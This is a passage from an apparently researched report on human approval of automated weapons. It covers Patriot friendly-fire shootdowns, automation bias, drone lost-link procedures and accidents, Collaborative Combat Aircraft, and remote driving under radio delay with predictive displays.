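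The same feature can explain both results, because strikes went ahead without waiting for a busy operator, even when the operator should have stopped them. Cummings and Mitchell saw evidence of automation bias among the people who used management by exception. With only three people per display, though, the difference in friendly targets destroyed could be due to chance.

Cummings also studied an interface for controllers who redirect Tactical Tomahawk cruise missiles. In a test with a simple mock-up of a decision aid, Cummings found a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. The finding helped in deciding which tasks to automate, but a test with a mock-up cannot measure how often a trained crew would accept a bad target.

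The participants in the four-aircraft experiment were students and military personnel competing for a $50 prize, and a wrong or missed veto could not kill anyone. Real danger might make a crew check more carefully or fire sooner.

*Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* tested pilots, air traffic controllers and people with neither background on an unmanned-aircraft simulator, using both consent and exception. It found no significant differences in performance, workload or situational awareness between the groups or between the schemes. This gives some support to using students in place of professionals in experiments, but the test may also have been too small or too easy to reveal a difference. Flying experience also differs from experience in judging targets.

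### Why a crewed missile battery is relevant

Patriot is a US Army air-defense system made up of a radar, launchers and a control van where operators watch a screen. The crew cannot see its targets, so it judges them by symbols that software has assigned, and it may have only seconds to approve or stop an attack. An operator whose drone identifies targets by itself is in much the same position, although Patriot is not an unmanned vehicle and its crew does not depend on a long radio link to control the weapon. Unlike most armed drones, Patriot has also been the subject of official inquiries into wrong decisions in combat. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of the operator's role in air defense, examines Patriot alongside three cases in which missiles brought down airliners.

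The comparison is limited because a Patriot crew may itself be the target and can die if it waits, while the operator of a drone circling a parked truck is usually safe and can look again. Patriot therefore shows how approval works when there is very little time to decide and a mistaken refusal can be fatal.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, as under management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as under management by exception. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and software is more likely to confuse one object with another.

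Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reports that crews were first told not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the engagement. Apparent success then led to trust in the system, and the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

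### The Tornado, March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew fired a missile that killed the pilot and navigator.

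The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria were too broad. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.

The software also took into account that the jet did not answer an electronic identification signal. Aircraft carry equipment that replies to such signals automatically, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft shared, but it had not loaded the codes. The missing reply was therefore weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

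The crew also could not easily check with anyone else. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached its headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The inquiry thought this picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the track as friendly.

The Ministry of Defence estimates that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different events, but even a minute leaves little time for a call through another battery. The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly,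 engage early and to trust the Patriot system." Their training focused on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

The British summary does not name the operating mode, but it describes a decision by the crew to launch. That decision followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. The crew had confirmed that the track met the machine's criteria, but the criteria were wrong for the situation. The crew had no other source to consult, so their approval could add little to the software's conclusion.

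The British recommendations mostly concerned the aircraft and the airspace. They included research into failures of the Tornado's identification equipment, a cockpit warning for every kind of failure, an identification check with a controller after each takeoff, and closer coordination between the people who planned flights and those who ran operations.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a human step. According to Hawley, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. On April 2, a track appeared that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The attack killed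 Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier.

By this account, the order worked as an approval even though the tactical director had not meant it as one. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure. He attributes the track to radar interference and says no ballistic missile was there. In his view, the interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the jet instead.

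Central Command described a mistake that involved more deliberation. According to its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command center, which made the same error. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain why both batteries and the command center made the same mistake.

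Agreement between operators is valuable only if their errors have different causes. Suppose two batteries each mistake one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same aircraft once in a million cases. But if the same interference or software flaw misleads both, the second report adds almost nothing. A second approver who sees the same symbol on another screen can be misled in the same way.

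An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crew did what the Army had trained it to do. Central Command decided no discipline was warranted.

### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's record in the whole campaign and called the missile defense a substantial success. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles it had to engage in that time, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

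Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties amount to one in 20,500. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, and by Hawley's count 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. A crew that thought of the thousands of jets passing safely would have had good reason to trust the system. Once a "hostile" symbol appeared, the 18% was more relevant, and it was high enough to justify checking again.

The first figure understates the risk to a jet near a battery, because not every sortie passed one. Still, the comparison shows that a system can be reliable overall but doubtful when it proposes to fire. The Board noted that with so many friendly flights, even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

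The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It judged this design suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for skies with many friendly aircraft. It recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control. It also recommended repairing the identification system, which had performed poorly in exercises before the war, and improving how air-defense units share information.

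### The case that approval becomes a formality

Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. Air-defense systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control," but he writes that users considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids create accountability problems. If the approval is a formality, the record names a person as the decision-maker even though the software in effect made the choice.

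The shootdowns support this argument, but they do not show how common such approvals are. Calculating *b*, the share of wrong proposals that crews approved, also requires the number of false tracks they refused, which the published summaries do not give. If crews had fired on two of 100 false tracks, their review would have stopped 98 errors, whereas if they had faced only those two, it would have stopped none. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in the 1991 war, which suggest that at least some errors stopped short of a shootdown, but he does not say who or what stopped them.

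Hawley also has a personal stake in the argument, because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper that the Army did not act on. But the other inquiries support much of his criticism. The British found that crews had learned to trust the system, and the Army's own board criticized training based on "rote drills."

### Whether training and design restore judgment

Those who think human approval can still work blame poor preparation and poor design. They expect better training to help crews recognize false alarms, better displays to show them the reasons for doubt, and fewer queries to leave more time for each one.

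The Army tried some of this. After 2003, it added oversight to Patriot's chain of command, trained crews on similar incidents and taught them to question the software's classifications. It also developed new software and a larger command team to give decision-makers more complete information. In the 2006 operational test of these changes, Hawley observed that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too frequent.

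The crews in that test never received the training they needed, so it does not prove that training fails. They completed the scheduled sessions without reaching the performance goals. An Army evaluation concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that training was still not substantially longer and that similar errors continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

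Hawley also doubts that any amount of training is enough for a task that people are naturally bad at, such as watching a screen for hours when almost nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." But Hawley points to organizations that stay alert in dangerous work, including air traffic control and the crews of nuclear submarines. They habitually suspect that something is wrong, the opposite of what Patriot crews had learned.

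The problem extends beyond Patriot and the Army. In December 2024, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg mistook a friendly F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that another missile missed a second jet by about 100 feet. Investigators criticized the cruiser's lack of training with the rest of its carrier group and of "forceful backup" on board. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link had been down for about three hours and that nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first sign of the mistake.

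As in the Tornado case, the Gettysburg's crew had weak links to other units, and training had not prepared people to work together. These findings do not establish that the crew trusted its software too much. Investigators placed much of the blame on the ship's commanding officer, whereas Central Command had found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

There is less evidence that better displays would help. People have been found to treat all probabilities alike when they cannot see the uncertainty. This suggests that a display should show it, but does not prove that crews would then make better decisions within seconds. The MIT display that warned of busy periods had also seemed helpful, but its users became absorbed in adjusting the schedule. In the Tornado case, a clearer version of the same symbol would have done little, because the crew needed information that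 its battery did not have.

Fewer queries give an operator more time for each, and in the MIT experiment operators' strategies held up fairly well across the displays when the workload was low. But a crew that rarely has to decide gets little practice, and Vane's description fits a job with very few decisions. Drills with realistic false alarms could make up for some of this if they include cases the crew does not expect.

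Adding another approver can delay the answer until it is too late. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley also warns that in a mass attack, operators who distrust the software can hold it back when it needs to act quickly.

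Some of the judgment can happen before the short decision window opens. Officers preparing for the war could have limited the software's criteria to missiles Iraq was known to have. They could also have loaded the missing identification codes and routed returning jets away from the batteries. They could have made each of these decisions over hours or days, with information from outside the battery.

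## Aircraft on a delayed or lost link

The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, may be on a different continent from the aircraft, whereas Patriot crews work close to their launchers. In August 2025, a pilot and a sensor operator in South Dakota were flying a Reaper in the region of US Central Command, which includes the Middle East. Commands and images travel such distances by satellite, which delays them. The delay hardly matters while the autopilot holds a course, but it makes landing by hand dangerous.

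### Satellite delay and runway crews

When a pilot flies an aircraft by satellite, distance alone sets a minimum delay. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at an altitude of about 35,800 kilometers. An image from the aircraft travels at least 71,600 kilometers up to the satellite and down again, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The pilot's correction takes just as long to travel back. So even if the pilot reacts instantly, at least 0.48 seconds pass between a gust of wind and the aircraft's response to the correction. Encryption, video compression and ground relays add to the delay.

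The MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, cruises at 84 miles per hour and covers about 18 meters during a 0.48-second delay. If processing brought the total delay to 1.5 seconds, the aircraft would cover 56 meters. The delay also makes pilots overcorrect. A pilot who sees the nose drop pulls back, sees no change and pulls harder. Then both corrections take effect and the nose rises too far. The pilot has time to recover at 3,000 meters but not just above the runway.

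The US Air Force responded by stationing a second crew at the airfield. According to the Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-1B T/N 06-3174, Jalabad, Afghanistan*, this launch and recovery crew controls the aircraft over a direct radio link instead of a satellite link. The crew takes off, climbs to a set altitude, checks the systems and hands the aircraft over to a crew in the United States, coordinating by internet chat or telephone. The distant crew flies the mission and hands the aircraft back for landing. On the flight under investigation, the first handover came seven minutes after takeoff.

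With automatic takeoff and landing, the aircraft makes the rapid corrections itself, so the satellite delay no longer affects them. The distant crew can order a landing and watch for a reason to abort it, and a one-second delay matters much less for those tasks. This reduces the need for pilots at the airfield. The MQ-9 can take off and land automatically, but local crews are still used. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 13-004245*, on the loss of the aircraft flown from South Dakota, notes that the contractor Amentum provides launch and recovery pilots and sensor operators around the world.

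### The lost-link routine

An aircraft cannot stop in place as a ground robot can, so its pilot loads a preset route for it to fly if it loses contact. The Air Force calls this route the emergency mission. Routines differ between aircraft and missions, but a typical one runs as follows:

1. The aircraft stops receiving commands and a timer starts.
2. The crew gets a warning. In the July 2011 loss of a Predator, the picture froze and the displays showed that data had stopped arriving.
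3. When the timer runs out, the autopilot starts the preset route. The crew mutes the command link, which means it stops transmitting, so that a stray command cannot pull the aircraft off the route.
4. The aircraft may circle at a chosen place while it waits for the link to return.
5. The crew tries to reconnect and asks others to look for the aircraft. In 2011, the crew contacted air traffic control after three minutes. After 12 minutes, it asked the launch and recovery crew to try a direct radio link.
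6. If the satellite link stays down, the route brings the aircraft back within radio range of its base.
7. The local crew takes control and lands it. If nobody can connect and the aircraft cannot land by itself, it will eventually run out of fuel, so planners need to choose a place where it can come down without hurting anyone.

The lost-link routine is a default action that the crew keeps updating during the flight. A Predator that has flown straight for an hour since the last update is 84 miles from where the crew expected the route to begin. If the link fails then, the aircraft may first fly those 84 miles back, using fuel it needs to get home. The straight line back may also cross a mountain, a storm or another aircraft's airspace that was not in the way before.

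Crew changes make an outdated route more likely. The crew in the July 2011 case was the fifth to fly the aircraft that day, counting the launch crew and relief crews. Each new crew takes over a route that somebody else planned and may need it immediately. In a September 2017 loss, the link failed within a minute of the new crew sitting down.

### How lost-link routines affect air traffic controllers

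The route also affects air traffic controllers. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively tested several routines in a NASA simulation. Twelve retired controllers managed busy traffic into Los Angeles along with one drone modeled on the Predator. All of them had worked in the facility that handles this traffic, and they averaged 25 years' experience in approach control.

Each controller completed ten 17-minute runs, two in each of five conditions. In one condition, nothing went wrong. In three others, the drone lost its link and either turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or stayed on its planned course and returned to its planned altitude. In the last condition, the drone lost oil pressure and immediately descended about 10,000 feet to an emergency landing at an air base in the middle of the sector.

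Fern and colleagues found no significant differences in safety, efficiency or workload among the conditions, although they had expected sudden, large maneuvers to cause the most trouble. Controllers let aircraft come closer than the permitted distance an average of 0.60 times per run. This average ranged from 0.46 during the emergency landing to 0.83 when the drone turned back after one minute. The average distance other aircraft flew through the sector ranged only from 35.7 to 36.0 nautical miles across conditions.

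The controllers' preferences did follow the researchers' expectation. They liked it best when the drone kept to its planned course, next best when it turned back after eight minutes, then when it turned back after one minute, and least when it made an emergency landing, even though the emergency landing routine had the fewest losses of separation. Fern and colleagues recommend that standard routines keep changes of heading and altitude as small as possible, but they base this on the controllers' preferences, not on their measured performance.

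The experiment is weak evidence that the choice of routine makes no difference. With 12 people and two runs per condition, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every run included a drone, so the experiment can't show whether the drone's presence alone raised the workload. The traffic included no planned conflicts, and the controllers were used to making room for slow police aircraft. Regulators had approved most of the routines because they caused little disruption.

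The drone's pilot also called the controller from a script each time, and the drone then did what it was programmed to do. Real drones have been less predictable. Fern and colleagues mention incident reports of drones that left their assigned altitude or changed heading unexpectedly after losing a link. They also cite a lost-link procedure that did not go as the crew expected, in which an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a US Navy uncrewed helicopter, flew into restricted airspace around Washington in 2010. A controller who expects a drone to turn back may clear the airspace behind it while it continues straight ahead.

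When a drone leaves its route, the military may have to destroy it. In September 2009, a US fighter shot down an MQ-9 Reaper that was heading out of Afghan airspace after its crew had lost control of it. Shooting down a drone this way requires an armed aircraft close enough to catch it and a place where the wreckage can fall safely.

### March 2016: the command link returns unseen

On March 8, 2016, a Predator crashed because its command link came back without the crew knowing. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 07-3198* (2017) reconstructs the accident in detail.

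The pilot and sensor operator in Nevada had taken over the aircraft about 40 minutes earlier. While discussing the right climb speed with an instructor, they forgot to update a waypoint on the preset route and flew past it. As the pilot tried to correct this, the pilot's console locked up and both links failed. The lockup came from a software fault that certain sequences of selections could trigger.

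The first step of the lost-link checklist was to switch off the command link, but the crew could not do this from a locked console. They used the console checklist instead and moved control to the sensor operator's position, where the lever that had controlled the camera's zoom became the throttle. The lever was all the way back, in the idle position, and the checklist had no step for matching it to the old throttle setting.

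| Time (UTC) | Command link | Return link | What the aircraft did | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:54 | Down | Down | Switched to its preset route | Both links were down |
| About 15:06, for 5 to 7 seconds | Working | Working | Appeared on the display on its preset route, heading south | The preset route was working |
| Soon afterward | Working again after a brief interruption | Down | Turned northwest and began to descend | Both links were down and the aircraft was flying home |
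| About 15:21 | – | Down | Hit the ground | The aircraft was still flying home |

A satellite station had caused the brief interruption by muting the link. The aircraft would have stayed on its preset route while the link was muted, but the instructor asked the station to resume transmitting. The command link came back without the return link. The aircraft then followed the last settings on the console, which were a northwest heading, a fixed airspeed and an idle throttle. An aircraft with an idling engine can hold its airspeed only by descending, so the autopilot flew it into the ground.

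The preset route had worked until the restored link overrode it. The aircraft flew that route when it stopped receiving commands, but the crew judged the link by the images and data coming back. With only the return link down, the aircraft was still receiving commands, so it did not start the preset route, and the crew had no sign that their commands were getting through. U.S. Air Force investigators named this missing indication, together with the idle throttle and the airspeed setting, as the cause.

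They also blamed the checklists, neither of which covered both failures at once. More experienced pilots knew to mute the link before changing consoles, although the checklist did not include this step. The instructor's visit was unscheduled. The pilot, who had 74 hours in the Predator, believed that the instructor had taken charge, while the instructor believed that the pilot was still in charge.

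The aircraft was heading northwest when it dropped below radar coverage at 15:14, eight minutes after the crew had seen it flying south. During those eight minutes, the crew could also have asked air traffic controllers for its radar heading, which might have exposed the mistake.

A design change could also prevent this kind of accident. The ground station could regularly confirm to the aircraft that it is receiving images and data, and the aircraft could start its preset route if the confirmations stop. But crews would then lose control, perhaps often, of an aircraft that still responds to their commands. The return link failed so often that the investigators did not count its failure as a significant factor in the accident. The manufacturer, General Atomics, thought wrong encryption keys had probably caused the failure in this case.

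### Aircraft that never flew their preset routes

A preset route is useful only if the aircraft can still fly. On July 10, 2011, a Predator carrying one Hellfire missile lost its return link over Afghanistan after about 19 hours in the air, about 20 nautical miles from the launch and recovery crew. Neither radar nor the local crew's direct link could locate the aircraft, and searchers never found any wreckage. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the crew had followed the right procedures. The search began three minutes after the link failed. An aircraft at cruising speed would have flown only about four miles by then, so the investigators thought it might already have crashed.

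General Atomics concluded that a single catastrophic failure had probably cut the link and made the aircraft uncontrollable. It identified several possible weak points, including the power board and flight computer board in the primary control module, a central part of the flight controls. Without wreckage, the investigators could not determine the cause.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 02-3100* describes a Predator that lost its link and crashed on August 21, 2017. It had been flying normally at about 13,000 feet, and its crew was still working on the problem when it crashed. There was no sign that the aircraft had tried to fly its preset route. The Air Force recovered the wreckage, and General Atomics concluded that the primary control module had most likely failed. Maintenance workers had replaced the module six days earlier because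 the previous one had malfunctioned, but the investigators found no fault with the installation.

Another Predator disappeared two weeks later, on September 4, 2017, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-1B, T/N 05-03143*. The crew lost the link within a minute of taking over, also at about 13,000 feet. Radar controllers and a fighter crew searched near the aircraft's last position and along its preset route but could not confirm that they had found it. Data recorded in the cockpit showed no malfunction beforehand.

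The official cause of the September loss is a lost link that the crew could not restore for unknown reasons. This does not explain the crash, because a working Predator should have flown its preset route. A failure like the one in August would fit the facts, but so would an undetected mistake in the route or a separate fault that began after the link failed.

These cases show why accident statistics by cause need to be read with care. The August loss would count as a flight-control failure and the September loss as a link failure, although the same kind of fault may have caused both. The classification may depend on whether anyone found the wreckage. Accident reports also leave out most cases in which an aircraft loses its link, flies its route and lands safely, because a safe landing does not need an accident investigation. Five accident reports therefore cannot show what share of link failures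 end in a crash, or what share of crashes begin with a link failure.

The MQ-9 flown from South Dakota was lost on August 31, 2025 because a chafed wire in the fuel control unit starved its engine of fuel, U.S. Air Force investigators found. Two automatic and two manual restart attempts failed. The crew kept control during the descent and chose a flat area for a forced landing. They lost the link only below 2,000 feet, then switched off the command link, the step that the locked console had prevented in 2016. The aircraft came down near the intended spot, but its landing gear collapsed, and U.S. forces later destroyed the wreckage. A count of accidents in which a link failed would include this one, although the engine failure had already forced the aircraft down.

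### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is now buying drones that should need less direct control. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are semi-autonomous jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. The two designs so far are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. The Air Force ordered both into production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). It wants at least 500 CCA by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

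The controlling pilot gives these aircraft tasks and leaves the flying to the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes a demonstration in which a pilot in an F-35 on the ground used a tablet to order an airborne MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, to carry out tactical maneuvers and change its coordinates. This showed that the commands could reach the drone, but a pilot in a parked jet has more attention to spare than one in combat.

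The U.S. Air Force states in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. This makes weapons release a case of management by consent.

Both designs have now fired a missile. The Air Force first flew them with inert weapons to check their handling, then tested in simulation whether they carried out an operator's commands precisely. In July 2026, it announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Anduril vice president Mark Shushnar told Breaking Defense (2026) that the company's software received a target track, and an operator beyond line of sight then gave the aircraft its task.

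The YFQ-42A followed in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that it was the first aircraft of this kind to fire a missile from an internal weapons bay, which helps keep the aircraft hard to detect on radar. The targets in both tests existed only as data. The tests show that an operator's order can lead to a missile launch when the equipment works, but not how often a pilot in combat would answer in time or whether the pilot could recognize a wrong target.

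Much less is public about what a CCA does when it loses its link. Shield AI (2026), which makes some of the software, distinguishes platform autonomy, which keeps the aircraft stable and flying, from mission autonomy, which makes tactical decisions. It says its mission software, Hivemind, can understand a commander's intent and carry on where the "datalink goes dark." The company flew Hivemind on a YFQ-44A, but its description of the flight doesn't establish that it cut the link. The company also doesn't specify whether carrying on means returning home, staying with the crewed fighters or continuing the mission.

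Dividing control between mission software and the autopilot could make the lost-link routine harder to test. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* names RTX Collins and Shield AI as suppliers of mission software for a common design that works on aircraft from several manufacturers. Each combination of mission software and aircraft needs a clear rule for which software takes over when the link fails. If the mission software steers toward a meeting point while the autopilot starts a route home, the aircraft needs to follow one of them consistently, and the pilot needs to know which one it will follow.

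The flight software can also fail by itself. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company changed the software, and flights resumed in May. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft. The company's explanation does not involve the link, but an aircraft without a link depends completely on its autopilot, as the Predator losses show.

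The rule that a human operator decides on every weapon release also leaves unclear whether an approval still holds if the link fails before the release. Suppose a pilot approves a shot, the link fails two seconds later, and the aircraft needs another 20 seconds to get into position. The pilot has made the decision, as the rule requires, but cannot cancel it if a friendly aircraft crosses the line of fire in the meantime. The aircraft could treat the approval as expired once the link fails, which would prevent this mistake but would also let an enemy stop an approved attack by jamming the link.

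## Ground vehicles on a delayed or lost link

A ground vehicle that loses its link can stop, while an aircraft has to keep flying. But a ground vehicle also loses contact more easily, drives within meters of obstacles, and may stop where the enemy can see it or where it blocks the vehicles behind it.

It loses contact more easily because the radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines. Over smooth, open ground, two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in meters can reach each other, if the signal is strong enough, at up to about

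4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometers

Over smooth ground, the line-of-sight limit for radio is about 12 kilometers if the robot and its operator both have antennas 2 meters high, and about 230 kilometers for an aircraft at 3,000 meters. But ground is rarely smooth, and one hill or apartment block between the robot and the operator can cut the range to a few hundred meters, while the aircraft's signal passes over most obstacles.

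### Driving under delay

At 40 km/h, a vehicle covers 5.6 meters in half a second and 11 meters in a second. To stop in front of an obstacle, a remote driver needs room for the distance the vehicle covers during the radio delay, the distance it covers while the driver reacts, and the braking distance. With *v* for speed, *τ* for the radio delay in both directions together, *r* for the driver's reaction time and *a* for the braking deceleration, the stopping distance is

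*v*(*τ* + *r*) + *v*² / (2*a*)

The table gives the highest speed at which a driver can stop in time, assuming a 1-second reaction time and braking at 5 meters per second squared. A rock might be visible on the screen from 20 meters away, but a ditch only from 8 meters.

| Radio delay, both ways (seconds) | Top speed, obstacle visible at 20 meters (km/h) | Top speed, obstacle visible at 8 meters (km/h) |
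|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 15 |
| 1 | 26 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 9 |

Real links have delays in this range. Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues collect several measurements in *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs* (unmanned ground vehicles). A car on a 3G phone network had an average round-trip delay of 0.12 seconds, with peaks above one second. A satellite link between Washington and California took about 0.75 seconds. Another vehicle had a delay of 0.33 seconds on a low-bandwidth radio link and 0.55 seconds on its video link, for a total of 0.88 seconds, which is longer than the satellite delay. Operators close to their vehicle can therefore have a long delay if the equipment is slow.

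In the 1960s, engineers began studying how people cope with delay, using remotely controlled mechanical arms. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how long a simple task took with a delay between the operator's hand and the arm. They found that they could predict this time, under certain conditions, from measurements made without delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, explains why. Without being told to, most operators made a movement, stopped, waited to see the result and made the next one. How long the task took depended on how much they did between waits.

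In a simple model, the operator waits out the delay once per movement. A task that takes 60 seconds in 12 movements without delay would take 72 seconds with a one-second delay and 96 seconds with a three-second delay. The operator can save time by making fewer, longer movements, but each one then goes further without correction.

This move-and-wait strategy also works for a slow robot. If it drives 10 meters in 5 seconds and then stops for 2 seconds while the operator checks the new picture, it covers 100 meters in about 70 seconds instead of 50. A truck under fire can't safely stop every 10 meters. Its remote driver has to keep steering before seeing the result of the last correction, and tends to overcorrect, as pilots do on a satellite link.

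*High Latency Unmanned Ground Vehicle Teleoperation Enhancement by Presentation of Estimated Future* (Moniruzzaman, Rassau and colleagues, 2022) measured this overcorrection with a commercial racing game. Drivers saw the game through a webcam, with the video delayed by 900 milliseconds and shown at ten frames per second. They took up to 205% longer to complete a course on roads and up to 147% longer off-road, and the vehicle's swings from side to side increased by up to 718%.

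Studies agree less about short delays. Zheng and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which a delay of 170 milliseconds significantly worsened drivers' performance at 55 mph (89 km/h). But *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) found no significant loss when the delay rose from 50 to 150 milliseconds. Its 29 participants, all students, drove through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic lights and slower vehicles to overtake. At 40 km/h a vehicle travels 1.1 meters in the extra 100 milliseconds, which a city driver can often make up for by braking a little earlier, whereas a driver trying to stay in lane at 89 km/h has less room for error.

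### How a predictive display works

A predictive display shows the driver where the vehicle probably is now, or where it will be when the next command arrives, although the newest picture is already old. Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at 11 meters per second, its video takes 0.6 seconds to reach the driver, and commands take 0.3 seconds to reach the vehicle. The display works roughly as follows:

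1. The vehicle stamps each picture with the time, so the control station knows that the newest one is 0.6 seconds old.
2. The control station keeps a list of the steering, throttle and brake commands whose effects are not yet visible in the picture.
3. Software applies those commands to a model of the vehicle. Here it calculates that the vehicle is now 6.6 meters beyond the point where the camera took the picture, and will be 9.9 meters beyond it when a command sent now arrives.
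4. The screen shows the result, either as an outline of the vehicle drawn over the old picture or as a picture altered to look as if the camera had already moved forward.

When the driver steers, the outline or the altered picture moves immediately, so the driver is less tempted to turn the wheel further. The vehicle itself still responds late.

Brudnak (2024), in *PREDICTIVE DISPLAYS FOR HIGH LATENCY TELEOPERATION*, a paper first presented in 2016, describes a display that runs a detailed model of the vehicle at the control station. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload* summarizes the results from a simulator, where a 500-millisecond delay reduced speed by 30%, increased deviation from the path by 148% and increased heading error by 180%. Compared with the delay alone, adding the display increased speed by 29% and reduced deviation by 35% and heading error by 42%. These figures imply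 that drivers with the display reached about 90% of their undelayed speed, but with about 60% more deviation and heading error than without the delay.

Detailed models are hard to build, so Zheng and colleagues tested a predictor that needs no model of the vehicle. It estimates each quantity, such as speed or position, from its delayed reports. With *y* for the true value, *ŷ* for the estimate and *δ* for the delay in one direction, the estimate changes at the rate

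*ŷ*′(*t*) = *y*′(*t* − *δ*) + *λ*[*y*(*t* − *δ*) − *ŷ*(*t* − *δ*)]

The first term on the right is the latest reported rate of change. The second corrects the estimate by comparing the latest report with the predictor's estimate for the same moment. The gain *λ* sets how strong this correction is. If it is too small, errors linger. If it exceeds π/(2*δ*) for a constant delay, the corrections make the estimate unstable. For a delay of 0.3 seconds, that limit is about 5.2 per second.

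At a constant speed, the estimated position settles on the true one. The estimate goes wrong when the vehicle brakes or turns, because the change has not yet appeared in the reports. Drivers in an earlier pilot study were most sensitive to errors in heading, so Zheng and colleagues also tested a blended version that averages the predictor's heading with the heading from a simple model of how the vehicle responds to the steering wheel.

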